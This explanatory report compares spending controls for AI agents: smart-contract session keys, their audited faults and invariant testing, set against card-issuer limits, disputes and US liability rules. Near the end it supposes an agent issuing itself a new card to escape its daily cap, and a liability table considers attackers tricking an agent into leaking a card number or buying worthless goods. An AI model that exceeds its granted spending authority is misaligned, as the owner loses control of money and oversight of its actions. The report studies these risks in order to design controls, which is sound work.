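This was correct only if the old approval was still unused when the new one took effect, but the account checked a whole batch of calls before making any of them. If an earlier call in the batch used up the old approval, the new approval released another 100 USDC without changing the counter. By repeating this, a malicious key holder could have taken the account's whole USDC balance. Belenkov and colleagues rated the fault high.

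Alchemy now counts every approval at its full amount, so an agent that renews an unused approval loses some of its allowance without spending anything. The change also solved a related problem, in which another module could alter an approval between the check and the call.

To close this route, a limit should either refuse approvals or count each one in full, without subtracting any figure that another call can change. In the MetaMask code that Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze reviewed in April 2025, the multi-token daily cap accepts only plain ether payments and calls to `transfer`, so an agent under that cap can't grant approvals. Coinbase's manager contract does use approvals, but according to Cantina's March 2026 review, *Coinbase*, it approves the exact amount of each withdrawal just before taking the tokens, which leaves nothing to withdraw later. Neither design cancels existing approvals.

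### Payments authorized by a signature

Three standards let an agent pay by signing a message that somebody else submits:

| Standard | What the signature permits | What moves the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| EIP-2612 (`permit`) | A token approval | A later withdrawal by the approved address |
| EIP-3009 | One transfer of a fixed amount to a named recipient | The token contract, once somebody submits the signature |
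| Permit2 | A withdrawal of up to the signed amount | A shared contract that the payer has approved in advance |

x402 payments can use EIP-3009 or Permit2. A smart account can't count them towards a daily total, because the ERC-1271 signature check is read-only. It can't check the amount either, because it receives only a hash and a signature.

A read-only check also can't mark a signature as used. In an audit of Uniswap's Calibur account, OpenZeppelin (2025) noted that the same signature can pass the check repeatedly, so the contract requesting the check has to prevent reuse.

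Several serious audit findings arose because a signature left out something important. Cantina's *Coinbase Spend Permissions Contract Audit* reports two critical faults from 2024 that could have let an attacker drain smart accounts. Both involved ERC-6492, a format for signatures from accounts that don't yet exist on the chain. According to a blog post about the format, *Part 2*, the signed message did not include the number identifying which owner had signed, so an attacker could change it. Coinbase fixed both faults. Cantina's *Coinbase x402* reports a milder case in contracts for x402 payments through Permit2.

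| Code | What the signature left out | Possible result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Sessions, 2024 | The account's address | A signature for one account worked on another with the same signer | High |
| Smart Sessions, 2024 | The session's ID | Somebody could attach one session's policies to another | High |
| Spend Permissions, 2024 | The number of the owner who signed | An attacker could drain the account | Critical |
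| Sequence, 2025 | The wallet's address | Somebody could repeat a payment from a second wallet | Medium |
| Sequence, 2025 | The rest of the batch | Somebody could run part of a batch alone | High |
| x402 with Permit2 | Who could settle the payment | A stranger could settle it for a different amount | Low |

Participants in the Sequence contest found that the wallet address was missing from the signed data, about a year after Holterhus and colleagues found a similar error in Smart Sessions. In the contest's test, a session key signed a payment of 1 ETH from one wallet, and the same signature could then be used to take 1 ETH from another wallet with identical settings. Fourteen participants reported the error, so it wasn't hard to spot. If an owner sets up several agents' accounts in the same way, a fault like this could turn one approved payment into several.

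In the x402 case, the payer signs a maximum amount, and a facilitator later settles for the actual price. The signature covered the recipient but not who could submit the payment, so a stranger could have settled a 5 USDC purchase at its 20 USDC maximum. Coinbase added the facilitator's address to the signed message. The facilitator can still choose any amount up to the maximum, so a spending counter should record 20 USDC when the agent signs, even if the expected price is 5 USDC.

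A complete signature covers the account, the chain, the recipient, the amount, a nonce, an expiry time and every call in the batch. That prevents strangers from altering or reusing a payment, but it doesn't make the payment count towards a cap. To stop payments from bypassing the cap through signed off-chain messages, the account should reject the session key's signatures on those messages.

If the agent needs x402, the owner has two ways to keep a limit:

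- **With Permit2**, the account can approve the shared contract for only 100 USDC at a time and count that approval towards the daily cap. The agent can then sign any number of payments, but Permit2 can't withdraw more than 100 USDC until the account renews the approval.
- **With EIP-3009**, there is no approval to restrict, so the agent should pay from a separate wallet with a small balance.

If a signing service holds the key, the limits also depend on how it handles requests that no rule covers. Cobo's policy engine, like Privy's, rejects them by default, so rules written only for transfers don't allow message signing.

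### Calls that change the account's own settings

A session key might also be able to change the rules that limit it. Alchemy's account was meant to let only the owner replace its code or remove its modules. But it also accepted these commands from itself, so that an owner could make several changes in one batch.

Alchemy had assumed that only the owner could make the account call itself. But a session key could also do this if it had no restrictions on which contracts it could call, so it could run commands meant for the owner. Belenkov and colleagues rated the flaw as medium severity. Alchemy now rejects any call to the account itself that comes through a module.

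A separate mistake in one logical condition made the problem worse. According to the code's comments, the account was supposed to be able to call only two of its functions without a further check. The condition used "or" instead of "and", so every function was exempt from the check. Alchemy corrected the condition.

Smart Sessions had a similar weakness in 2024. The module should have refused when a key called one of the account's own functions and the owner had set no policy for that function. Instead, it treated an internal code meaning "try the fallback policies" as a normal result and used it in the calculation, so the outcome was unpredictable. Holterhus and colleagues rated the flaw high severity, and Rhinestone replaced the check with one that fails when there is no policy.

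The general rule is to refuse every call from the agent to the account itself, its modules or any manager contract, unless the owner has listed the function. For example, an agent with a Spend Permission may need to call `spend`, but it never needs to call a function that adds owners.

The manager contract needs particular scrutiny. Base explains that Coinbase's manager becomes an owner of the user's smart account. Its code makes only token and ether payments, so agents can't reach the account's settings. But a serious fault in that code would expose the whole account, not just the daily allowance.

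### Permitted trades at bad prices

An agent can also lose money through trades that satisfy every rule. Suppose it may swap up to 100 USDC a day for ether. A 100 USDC swap counts the same toward the cap whether the account receives $99 or $1 worth of ether.

MetaMask has a contract for swaps made under signed permissions. The contract requires MetaMask's price service to sign the details of each swap, but Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze found that it doesn't check how much the account receives. They rated the issue medium severity and recommended enforcing a minimum amount. MetaMask acknowledged the finding and replied that it trusts its service to supply suitable terms. The contract also accepts the same signed price repeatedly until it expires, which MetaMask considers acceptable.

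These decisions may be reasonable for a wallet company, but they make the owner's protection against bad prices depend on MetaMask's service. To enforce that protection on-chain, the contract should compare the account's balance before and after the swap and revert if the gain is too small. At a price of $2,484 per ether, 100 USDC buys about 0.0403 ETH. An owner who accepts a 1 per cent loss, including fees, would set the minimum gain at 0.0399 ETH.

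It must be impossible to run a trade without its price check. In an example from the Sequence contest, a batch swapped one token for another, used the proceeds, swapped back and then checked that the wallet hadn't lost money. Because the session key signed each call separately, somebody could run the first swap alone and profit from the price movement without triggering the final check. Code4rena's report recommended that each signature cover the whole batch.

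Balance checks can also interfere with one another. An August 2024 review by Consensys Diligence (2024) found that a MetaMask payment condition could change the account's final state so that it contradicted other conditions. MetaMask fixed the problem, but in October Consensys Diligence (2024) still advised users to be "extra cautious" about relying only on a balance change, because a general-purpose system allows many combinations of actions.

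### Do the same faults recur?

Faults in what a signature covers appeared in Smart Sessions and Spend Permissions in 2024 and again in Sequence in 2025. OpenZeppelin's 2025 audit of Calibur also recommended adding two fields to the signed hash, though it rated the problem low severity. The audits of MetaMask and Coinbase since 2025 report no fault as serious as Alchemy's uncounted approvals.

The April 2025 audit of MetaMask found problems with failed transfers, swap prices and missing expiry dates, and a multi-token cap that searched its whole list of tokens on every payment. With 100 tokens, payments in those near the end of the list might have needed more gas than a block allows. MetaMask fixed this by letting the caller state the token's position in the list. In August, Ortner and Santos (2025) reviewed the wallet component through which users grant permissions. This component needs its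 own audit because a contract will enforce the wrong limit if the wallet shows the owner one amount and has them sign another.

Coinbase's record has improved since the two critical faults. In a public competition that began on 30 October 2024, researchers made 395 submissions for a share of Base's $75,000 reward. Cantina's *Coinbase Spend Permissions Competition Audit* lists six low-severity findings and 11 informational ones, all of which Coinbase acknowledged but did not fix. Cantina's separate *Coinbase Spend Permissions ERC-6492 Audit* found no critical vulnerabilities.

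SpendRouter, an addition to Spend Permissions, has the owner sign a permission that names both the agent that may trigger a payment and the address that receives it. The router forwards the money in the same transaction, so the data-buying agent would never hold the USDC and couldn't redirect it to another address. The owner would still need a separate permission for each supplier, each with its own cap. Auditors reviewed SpendRouter twice in March 2026 and found no issues above low severity. Base's project page had not yet given an address for a live version.

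### Losses of real money

The audits describe what attackers could have done, usually with a test to prove it. Much less is documented about spending limits that failed with real money. Kumar, in *Security Deep Dive*, describes a theft in February 2026 in which a victim signed one malicious `permit` message and lost gold-backed tokens worth about $92,000. This confirms that thieves use signed messages to take tokens, but Kumar doesn't mention a spending limit, so the theft isn't evidence that one failed.

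We can learn little about limits from many other thefts, because the thief had the account's original private key. Documented failures may be scarce because the limits work well, or equally because few valuable accounts use them or because victims and companies don't publish the details. An owner can't estimate a failure rate from so few cases, so most assurance has to come from testing the code.

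### Testing a daily cap

Ordinary tests check examples a programmer has thought of, such as whether the account refuses a payment of 101 USDC. When Belenkov and colleagues audited Alchemy's account, its 360 tests had missed both high-severity faults. The suite grew to 417 tests after the repairs.

Invariant testing instead starts from a statement that must stay true whatever anyone does. For a fixed daily cap, let:

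- A be the cap, 100 USDC
- S be the contract's own record of what the agent has spent today
- O be the test's separate record of what the agent has released today, counting every transfer, the full amount of every token approval and the maximum of every signed payment

The invariant is:

**O ≤ S ≤ A**

The right-hand part means the contract never records more than 100 USDC of spending, and the left-hand part means it has counted everything the agent released. Testing only S ≤ A isn't enough. In Alchemy's old code, the first approval of 100 USDC brought both O and S to 100. After the account used up that approval and granted another in the same batch, O was 200 but S was still 100, so S ≤ A still held even though the agent had released twice the limit.

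For plain transfers, a correct cap preserves the invariant. At the start of the day, O and S are both zero, so the invariant holds. Suppose it still holds when the agent asks to pay x. The contract accepts only if x ≤ A − S, and then adds x to S, so S stays at most A. The payment also adds x to O, so O is still no greater than S. If the contract counts a transfer that fails, S rises and O doesn't, so the invariant still holds.

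Fuzzing is a way to search for exceptions. A program generates thousands or millions of random sequences of actions and checks the invariant after each one. It can find only faults that its actions can trigger, so for this cap it should include:

- batches as well as single calls
- a hostile contract that spends approvals immediately
- two session keys with different limits
- signed payments, including repeated signatures
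- payments in the seconds before and after midnight
- attempts to use a key after the owner has revoked it

A fuzzer would have needed to put two calls in one batch to find Alchemy's approval fault, and to use more than one key to find the shared permissions.

Formal verification aims to prove that the invariant holds for every possible sequence, including those no fuzzer has tried. The argument above is a small example, and specialized software can check a similar argument against the contract's code. In *A Policy Framework for Regulating External Calls in Smart Contracts*, Renieri and Galletta propose a formal method for stating and enforcing rules on the calls one contract makes to another.

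A proof covers only the stated property and the code included in the proof. If O leaves out signed payments, the proof does not cover x402. Faults can also come from shared code. Cantina reports two critical and three high-severity ones, all since fixed, in Solady, a library that supplies signature checks and account functions to other projects. Even a perfect proof that the contract enforces its cap does not protect an owner who typed 1,000 USDC but meant 100.

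## How card issuers' limits work, and how the two compare

The owner could instead give the data-buying agent a payment card with the same rules. The issuer, the bank or company that provides the card, can cap each payment, cap the daily total and restrict which sellers the agent pays. Many issuers apply these limits through a platform such as Stripe, Marqeta or Lithic, whose developer manuals explain what the limits cover and where they fail. The main difference from a smart account is that the issuer approves an amount first and the seller collects payment later, sometimes for a different amount.

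### From authorization to dispute

Suppose the agent enters its card number on a supplier's website to buy a $20 filing. Marqeta's *Gateway JIT Funding Scenarios* describes the process for a business that decides on its own cards' payments:

1. The supplier sends an authorization request to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which forwards it to Marqeta.
2. Marqeta sends the details to the business's server, which approves or declines.
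3. The answer goes back to the supplier. No money has moved yet.
4. If the answer was yes, the supplier submits a capture request for the final amount.
5. The network sends Marqeta a clearing record, and Marqeta completes the payment.

Between approval and capture, the issuer holds the $20 so that the agent can't spend it elsewhere. Sellers normally capture within 24 hours, according to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days. If the seller never captures, the hold expires, typically after seven days, according to Lithic's *Transaction Flow*. Some payments combine authorization and clearing in one message, so approval moves the money at once.

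| Stage | What happens | Can the issuer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The seller asks for approval of an amount | Yes |
| Incremental authorization | The seller asks to add to it, for example for hotel room service | Yes |
| Capture and clearing | The seller collects the money | No |
| Forced payment | The seller collects money without asking first | No |
| Dispute | The cardholder asks for money back | The payment has already gone through |

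Stripe says that spending controls, real-time approval and the card's status don't apply to captures, and that "captures for approved authorisations always succeed". An owner who freezes a stolen card therefore still pays for everything the issuer has already approved.

### What an issuer can limit

The three platforms offer similar limits, with different windows and different ways to identify sellers:

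| | Stripe | Marqeta | Lithic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each payment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time windows | Fixed, from midnight UTC | Day, week, month or the card programme's whole life | Fixed, from midnight US Eastern Time, or rolling |
| Cap on the number of payments | On virtual cards that cancel themselves | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of sellers | Category and country; individual sellers only in a private trial | Individual seller, category or group of categories | Category and country filters on limits |
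| The customer's server can decide | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lithic's *Velocity Limit Rules* allows rolling windows from 10 seconds to about 31 days. Lithic's older limits are also rolling, but they count a "month" as about 25 days. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes limits over a "rolling period", but its *Issuing spending controls* specifies that all date-based intervals start at midnight UTC. With a midnight reset, a thief can spend two days' allowance around midnight, as with a smart account's fixed window.

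A card platform can easily apply one cap to several cards, whereas each signed permission usually has its own allowance. On Stripe, a cardholder's limit covers all of that person's cards, and a replacement card shares the old card's spending total.

Some settings are also easy to get wrong. In Lithic's older system, a card limit of zero means no limit, but in the newer one it blocks every payment. According to Marqeta's *Controlling Spending*, a rule that names the hotel category allows or blocks hotels depending on the programme's default. Marqeta also can't apply a control to a single card, so an owner who wants separate controls for three agents would have to register each as a separate user. Stripe caps new cards at $500 a day unless the developer sets other limits. Mastercard's *Card Controls* requires at least one limit on every virtual card.

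**Identifying the seller.** A merchant category is a code for a type of business. Restricting a travel-booking agent's card to airlines and hotels makes sense, but a category for data services would let the data-buying agent pay many companies besides its three suppliers. Marqeta can match individual merchant IDs, which the seller's bank assigns. The match must be exact, but unlike an Ethereum address, a merchant ID can take several forms. The same seller may appear as `1234567890` through one bank and `000001234567890` through another, so the owner has to list every form or some legitimate purchases will fail.

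**Single-use cards.** Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* describes virtual cards that cancel themselves after a set number of payments. Declined payments don't count, and neither do uncaptured authorizations of $1 or less, because sellers often use those to test whether a card works. A single-use card allows only one such test.

**Approval by the owner's server.** As in a smart account, fixed rules can't distinguish a legitimate large purchase from a fraudulent one that looks similar, which Lithic's *About Authorization Intelligence* acknowledges. Platforms therefore let the owner's server decide on each authorization. Stripe sends it the amount, the seller's name, category and location, a fraud score, and any notes the owner attached to the card, such as an order number. The server can then check whether the owner ordered a filing from that seller, much like the signing services that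 check payments before they reach the blockchain.

The owner's server has to answer quickly. Stripe waits 2 seconds and then approves or declines according to the customer's settings. Lithic's *Fully Customize Authorizations* gives a limit of 6 seconds, after which Lithic declines. Fyatu, a smaller issuer, waits 1 second and then approves the payment if the programme has enough money. With that default, an attacker who can overload the server can bypass its checks.

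### Where card limits give way

A seller can collect more than the issuer approved. Restaurants add tips this way, and Stripe gives the example of a supplier that gets approval for $75 and then collects $92. An $80 cap on the card would have allowed the $75 authorization, but the final charge would have exceeded the cap by $12. At fuel pumps, the issuer first receives a request for $1, because nobody knows yet how much the driver will buy.

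A seller can also skip authorization and go straight to clearing, which the industry calls a force post. According to *Force-Post Simulation*, Galileo, another card platform, is "obligated to post all settlements", even those without a matching authorization. Lithic warns that spending limits can't block these charges and that they can exceed the cardholder's balance. Lithic also can't reject a capture that arrives after the authorization has expired. Purchases on a plane may reach the issuer only afterwards, because the payment terminal was offline.

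These exceptions also apply to single-use cards. In one of Stripe's examples, a seller charges $15 to a single-use card, the card is canceled automatically, and a forced charge of $5 still goes through. The owner can only dispute the second charge. This contradicts a claim by Ramp, a company that sells cards for agents, that limiting a card to one transaction "eliminates any risk of error or overspending".

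If the network can't reach the issuer's platform, it may decide on a payment on the issuer's behalf, which is called stand-in processing. For most Lithic customers, the network then declines the payment. Some large customers can choose approval instead, and Lithic warns them that the network can approve a payment their server declined if Lithic is too slow to pass on the answer. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* describes the same outcome and tells customers to treat such a payment as approved.

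Stand-in processing happens in practice. Pingoru's *Card Network Connectivity Disruption* (2026) relays a notice from Lithic that card networks made Lithic's decisions for five minutes on 13 May 2026, and that some results may have differed from normal. Marqeta's *Commando Mode* describes a separate fallback for when the customer's server fails, in which Marqeta decides by rules agreed in advance.

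Daily totals can also lag behind spending. Stripe adds them up on a "best-effort basis", with a delay of up to 30 seconds. Highnote's *Configure Velocity Controls* mentions a delay of up to 15 seconds. Lithic gives no figure but concedes that its method of computing totals "may result in exceeding the limit in some edge cases". At Stripe's maximum delay, an agent stuck in a loop, buying a $20 filing every second, could spend $600 before the first purchase counted towards its $100 daily cap.

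The owner can mostly work around the delay. Their server can keep its own total, add each $20 purchase before approving it, and decline any purchase that would take the total past $100. This requires the timeout setting to be "decline". Keeping only $100 in the balance behind the card also works for ordinary purchases, since Stripe declines any authorization that the balance can't cover. Neither precaution stops a seller from collecting too much.

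How much this matters depends on who is trying to take the money. Someone with a stolen card number can exploit the delay in updating the totals, but needs a seller's cooperation to force a charge or raise an amount. Sellers need an account with a bank to collect card payments, so there is normally a known business to pursue.

### Refunds, disputes and legal protection

The platforms differ on whether an agent can spend the money again after a seller voluntarily refunds a card payment. Marqeta restores the amount to the spending limit but still counts the payment towards any cap on the number of purchases. Lithic restores the amount only under a lifetime limit. If an agent with a $1,000 monthly limit buys something for $900 and gets a full refund, Lithic will still decline another $900 purchase five days later.

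If the seller refuses, the cardholder can dispute the charge. The network may then reverse the payment and take the money from the seller's side, which is called a chargeback. Stripe's manual shows how software can compare the $92 that the supplier collected with the $75 authorized and file a dispute for the $17 difference. The customer has to submit the dispute within 110 days of the payment clearing. A dispute may fail even if no authorization took place, since Lithic says only that forced and offline charges are "sometimes" subject to chargeback.

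US law also limits how much a consumer can lose. A consumer owes at most $50 for unauthorized use of a credit card. For a lost or stolen debit card, the limit is $50 if the consumer reports the loss within two business days of learning about it and $500 after that, though a consumer who leaves fraudulent transfers on a statement unreported for more than 60 days can lose more. These rules limit losses rather than spending, and a smart account has no equivalent. Regulation E, which sets the debit card limits, puts duties on financial institutions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* defines these as companies that hold a consumer's account or issue a means of access to it and agree to provide transfers. When the owner controls a smart account directly, there is usually no such company.

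### Is a purchase by the agent "unauthorized"?

Regulation E defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts "without actual authority" and from which the consumer gets no benefit (eCFR). The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer furnished the access device, meaning the card or its details, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person is no longer authorized to make transfers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) emphasizes the condition that the consumer furnished the device.

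That exclusion works against an owner who gives an agent a card. Under the regulation's official commentary, when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority they were given, the consumer is fully liable until the consumer notifies the bank. An agent that buys the wrong thing seems similar. Because software isn't a person, a bank might instead argue that the owner made the purchase using the agent as a tool, which would also leave the owner liable.

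Deception makes the question harder. The CFPB has said that a consumer whom a fraudster tricks into revealing account details has not furnished an access device, so the fraudster's transfers count as unauthorized. It wrote that guidance about deceived people. Applied to agents, the likely answers are:

| What happened | Unauthorized under Regulation E? |
|---|---|
| A thief steals the card number and uses it | Yes |
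| A thief tricks the owner into revealing the card number, then uses it | Yes, according to the CFPB |
| A thief tricks the agent into revealing the card number, then uses it | Probably, but the guidance covers only deceived consumers |
| An attacker tricks the agent into buying something worthless | Probably not, because the agent made the payment with a card the owner gave it |
| The agent misunderstands its instructions | Probably not |

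The last three answers are inferences from the text, and a court could disagree. The rule covers only consumers' accounts, so a company whose agent overspends on a debit card has to rely on its contract with the issuer and the network's dispute rules.

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes an agent that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. The user authorized the agent to pay, and the airline delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman argues that no current rule settles who should bear the loss. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, reports that merchants are liable by default for disputed purchases by agents, under network rules written for human buyers. If so, cardholders have some protection for now, but merchants have a reason to push for different rules.

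### Cards designed for agents

Several companies began selling cards or card-based wallets for agents in 2026. Most of their controls are the ordinary ones described above, applied to a card that belongs to one agent.

| Product | Status | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe Issuing for agents | Open to applications | A card for each agent, with caps, categories, single use and approval by the owner's server |
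| Link's wallet for agents, also from Stripe | Launched in April 2026 | A person reviews every request |
| Meow corporate cards | Described by the company in July 2026 | Agents can issue cards within controls the customer sets |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Launched in November 2026 | A person approves every purchase |
| Walmart Agent Profiles | Announced in October 2026 for the following month | Caps, or approval of each purchase |
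| Agent-specific virtual cards from FIS | Advocated in October 2026, with no product launched | Caps, lists of sellers and automatic expiry |

Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* says the Link wallet uses the same card tools that Stripe sells to businesses. The agent gets a one-time card or a token valid only for a particular purchase. sysdesign-wiki's *Stripe — Giving agents the ability to pay* (2026) quotes the condition that "today, each request requires the person's review". OpenAI's wallet has the same condition. Wagman expects it to disappear, since an agent that needs approval for every purchase only speeds up checkout. Until then, neither wallet would suit an agent that buys filings overnight.

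The business cards can work without a person. Stripe tells companies to apply for the product, though Nevermined, another payments company, describes it as a private preview. Stripe also says agents can pay with "agentic network tokens", which Visa or Mastercard creates from a Stripe card. The caps and approval rules that Stripe documents belong to the card behind the token.

FIS, a large payments processor, has so far only argued for agent-specific cards, according to Cross. Cross also reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab block third-party agents from moving customers' money. If they keep doing so, giving an agent its own card will often be more practical than letting it log in to the owner's bank.

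Some of these products let the agent create cards, which can let it get around its limits. Stripe customers with the right access can ask an agent to create cards and cardholders. If the data-buying agent could do this, it could issue itself a new card with the default limit of $500 a day, five times its allowance. A cap on the original cardholder wouldn't cover a new cardholder. Meow's *Corporate Cards for AI Agents* (2026) describes per-agent controls for cards that agents issue, and the owner should make sure that the agent can't change them. In Stripe's examples, a short command with a secret key changes a card's limits, so that key needs the same protection as a smart account's owner key.

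### The data-buying agent on a card and on a smart account

On a card, the owner would set limits of $20 per authorization and $100 per day. To limit purchases to the three suppliers, the owner could list their merchant IDs on Marqeta, or have their own server check the seller's name on Stripe. Marqeta's seller rules can have an end date, so the permission could stop after 30 days. On Stripe, the owner would deactivate the card after 30 days, though a purchase approved on the last day could still clear later.

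Both versions now have the same rules on paper, but they handle trouble differently:

| Event | Card | Smart account |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier tries to collect 26 dollars for a 20-dollar filing | It can succeed, and the owner can dispute the extra 6 | The supplier gets the 20 USDC in the call and can't take more |
| The filing never arrives | The owner can dispute the charge | The owner can only ask for a refund |
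| The agent buys the same filing twice | The owner's server can decline the second purchase | Both payments go through, unless a checking service must also sign |
| A thief steals the agent's card number or session key | The thief can buy from the three suppliers, and the owner can dispute the charges | The thief can pay the three suppliers up to 300 USDC in 36 hours, and the owner can't reverse it |
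| The system that applies the limit is unreachable | The network may approve the payment anyway | The payment doesn't happen |

The smart-account column applies to an agent that has a session key and pays by direct transfer. If the agent uses token approvals or signed payments instead, a seller can collect money later, as with a card.

| | Card | Smart account |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the limit | The issuer and its platform, and sometimes the network or the owner's server | The account's code, which the network's computers run |
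| How it identifies the payee | Merchant ID, name, category or country | Exact address |
| Time window | Fixed or rolling, depending on the platform | Usually fixed; rolling is possible but rare on Ethereum |
| Hardness of the cap | Sellers can exceed it, and totals can lag | Exact, if the code is correct and counts every way of paying |
| Delay | Approval in seconds, money usually within a day or two | One step, in a block (every 12 seconds on Ethereum) |
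| Reversibility | Refunds and disputes, for months | Refunds only if the recipient agrees |
| Who can change the rule | Anyone with the right API key, and the issuer | Whoever holds the owner key |
| Cost on small payments | High, because sellers usually pay a fixed fee | High on Ethereum itself, a fraction of a cent on cheaper networks |

The fees in the last row can be enough to decide between the two. US sellers commonly pay about 3 per cent plus 30 cents on an online card payment. A supplier can absorb the 90-cent fee on a 20-dollar filing, but the 30-cent charge alone makes it impossible to sell a one-cent request for a share price by card. Buyers who use single-use cards also pay for each card, and Nevermined lists Stripe's US price as 10 cents per virtual card. Ling and colleagues estimated that an x402 payment on Base cost about a quarter of a cent in gas.

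### The case for each

The best argument for cards is that they cover failures no spending rule can detect, such as data that never arrives. Suppose an agent makes five purchases a day for 30 days, and 2 per cent of them fail. With a smart account, the owner loses three payments of 20 USDC and has no procedure for recovering them. With a card, the owner can dispute all three, though each dispute may take more than $20 worth of somebody's time. The protection is therefore worth more for large purchases, and when a thief uses a stolen card number many times. Many more sellers also accept cards than USDC, so an owner who needs a particular supplier may have to use a card.

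Smart accounts have the advantage when the spending cap must not be exceeded. If the agent sends 20 USDC, the supplier can't raise the charge to 26, and no third party approves payments while the account's own checks are unavailable. The owner can read and test the code, whereas a card customer has to trust the platform's description of the limit and accept its exceptions. A seller can also take USDC without a merchant account, which suits small data services that sell to machines. Because completed payments can't be reversed, sellers don't have to raise prices to cover chargebacks.

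A card with a small balance and a server that approves each payment is usually the better choice for an agent that makes a few large purchases from ordinary companies. Card fees rule out a card for an agent that makes thousands of tiny purchases, and the smart-contract account's lack of disputes matters less there because each loss is small. The data-buying agent falls between the two. If its three suppliers are well-known companies that the owner could pursue over a missing filing anyway, the smart-contract account's exact cap matters more than the right to dispute. If they are unfamiliar, the card is safer.

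The two can be connected, but the combination doesn't have all the advantages of both. Bridge, which works with Stripe, offers cards that draw on money held on a blockchain. According to Bridge's developer documentation, a purchase triggers an on-chain withdrawal, and a seller who gets approval for a higher amount triggers another. Bridge turns off real-time approval of individual purchases by default because on-chain transactions take too long. The owner can spend stablecoins at ordinary shops, but without extra arrangements their own server can't check each purchase, which is the most precise way to limit a card.
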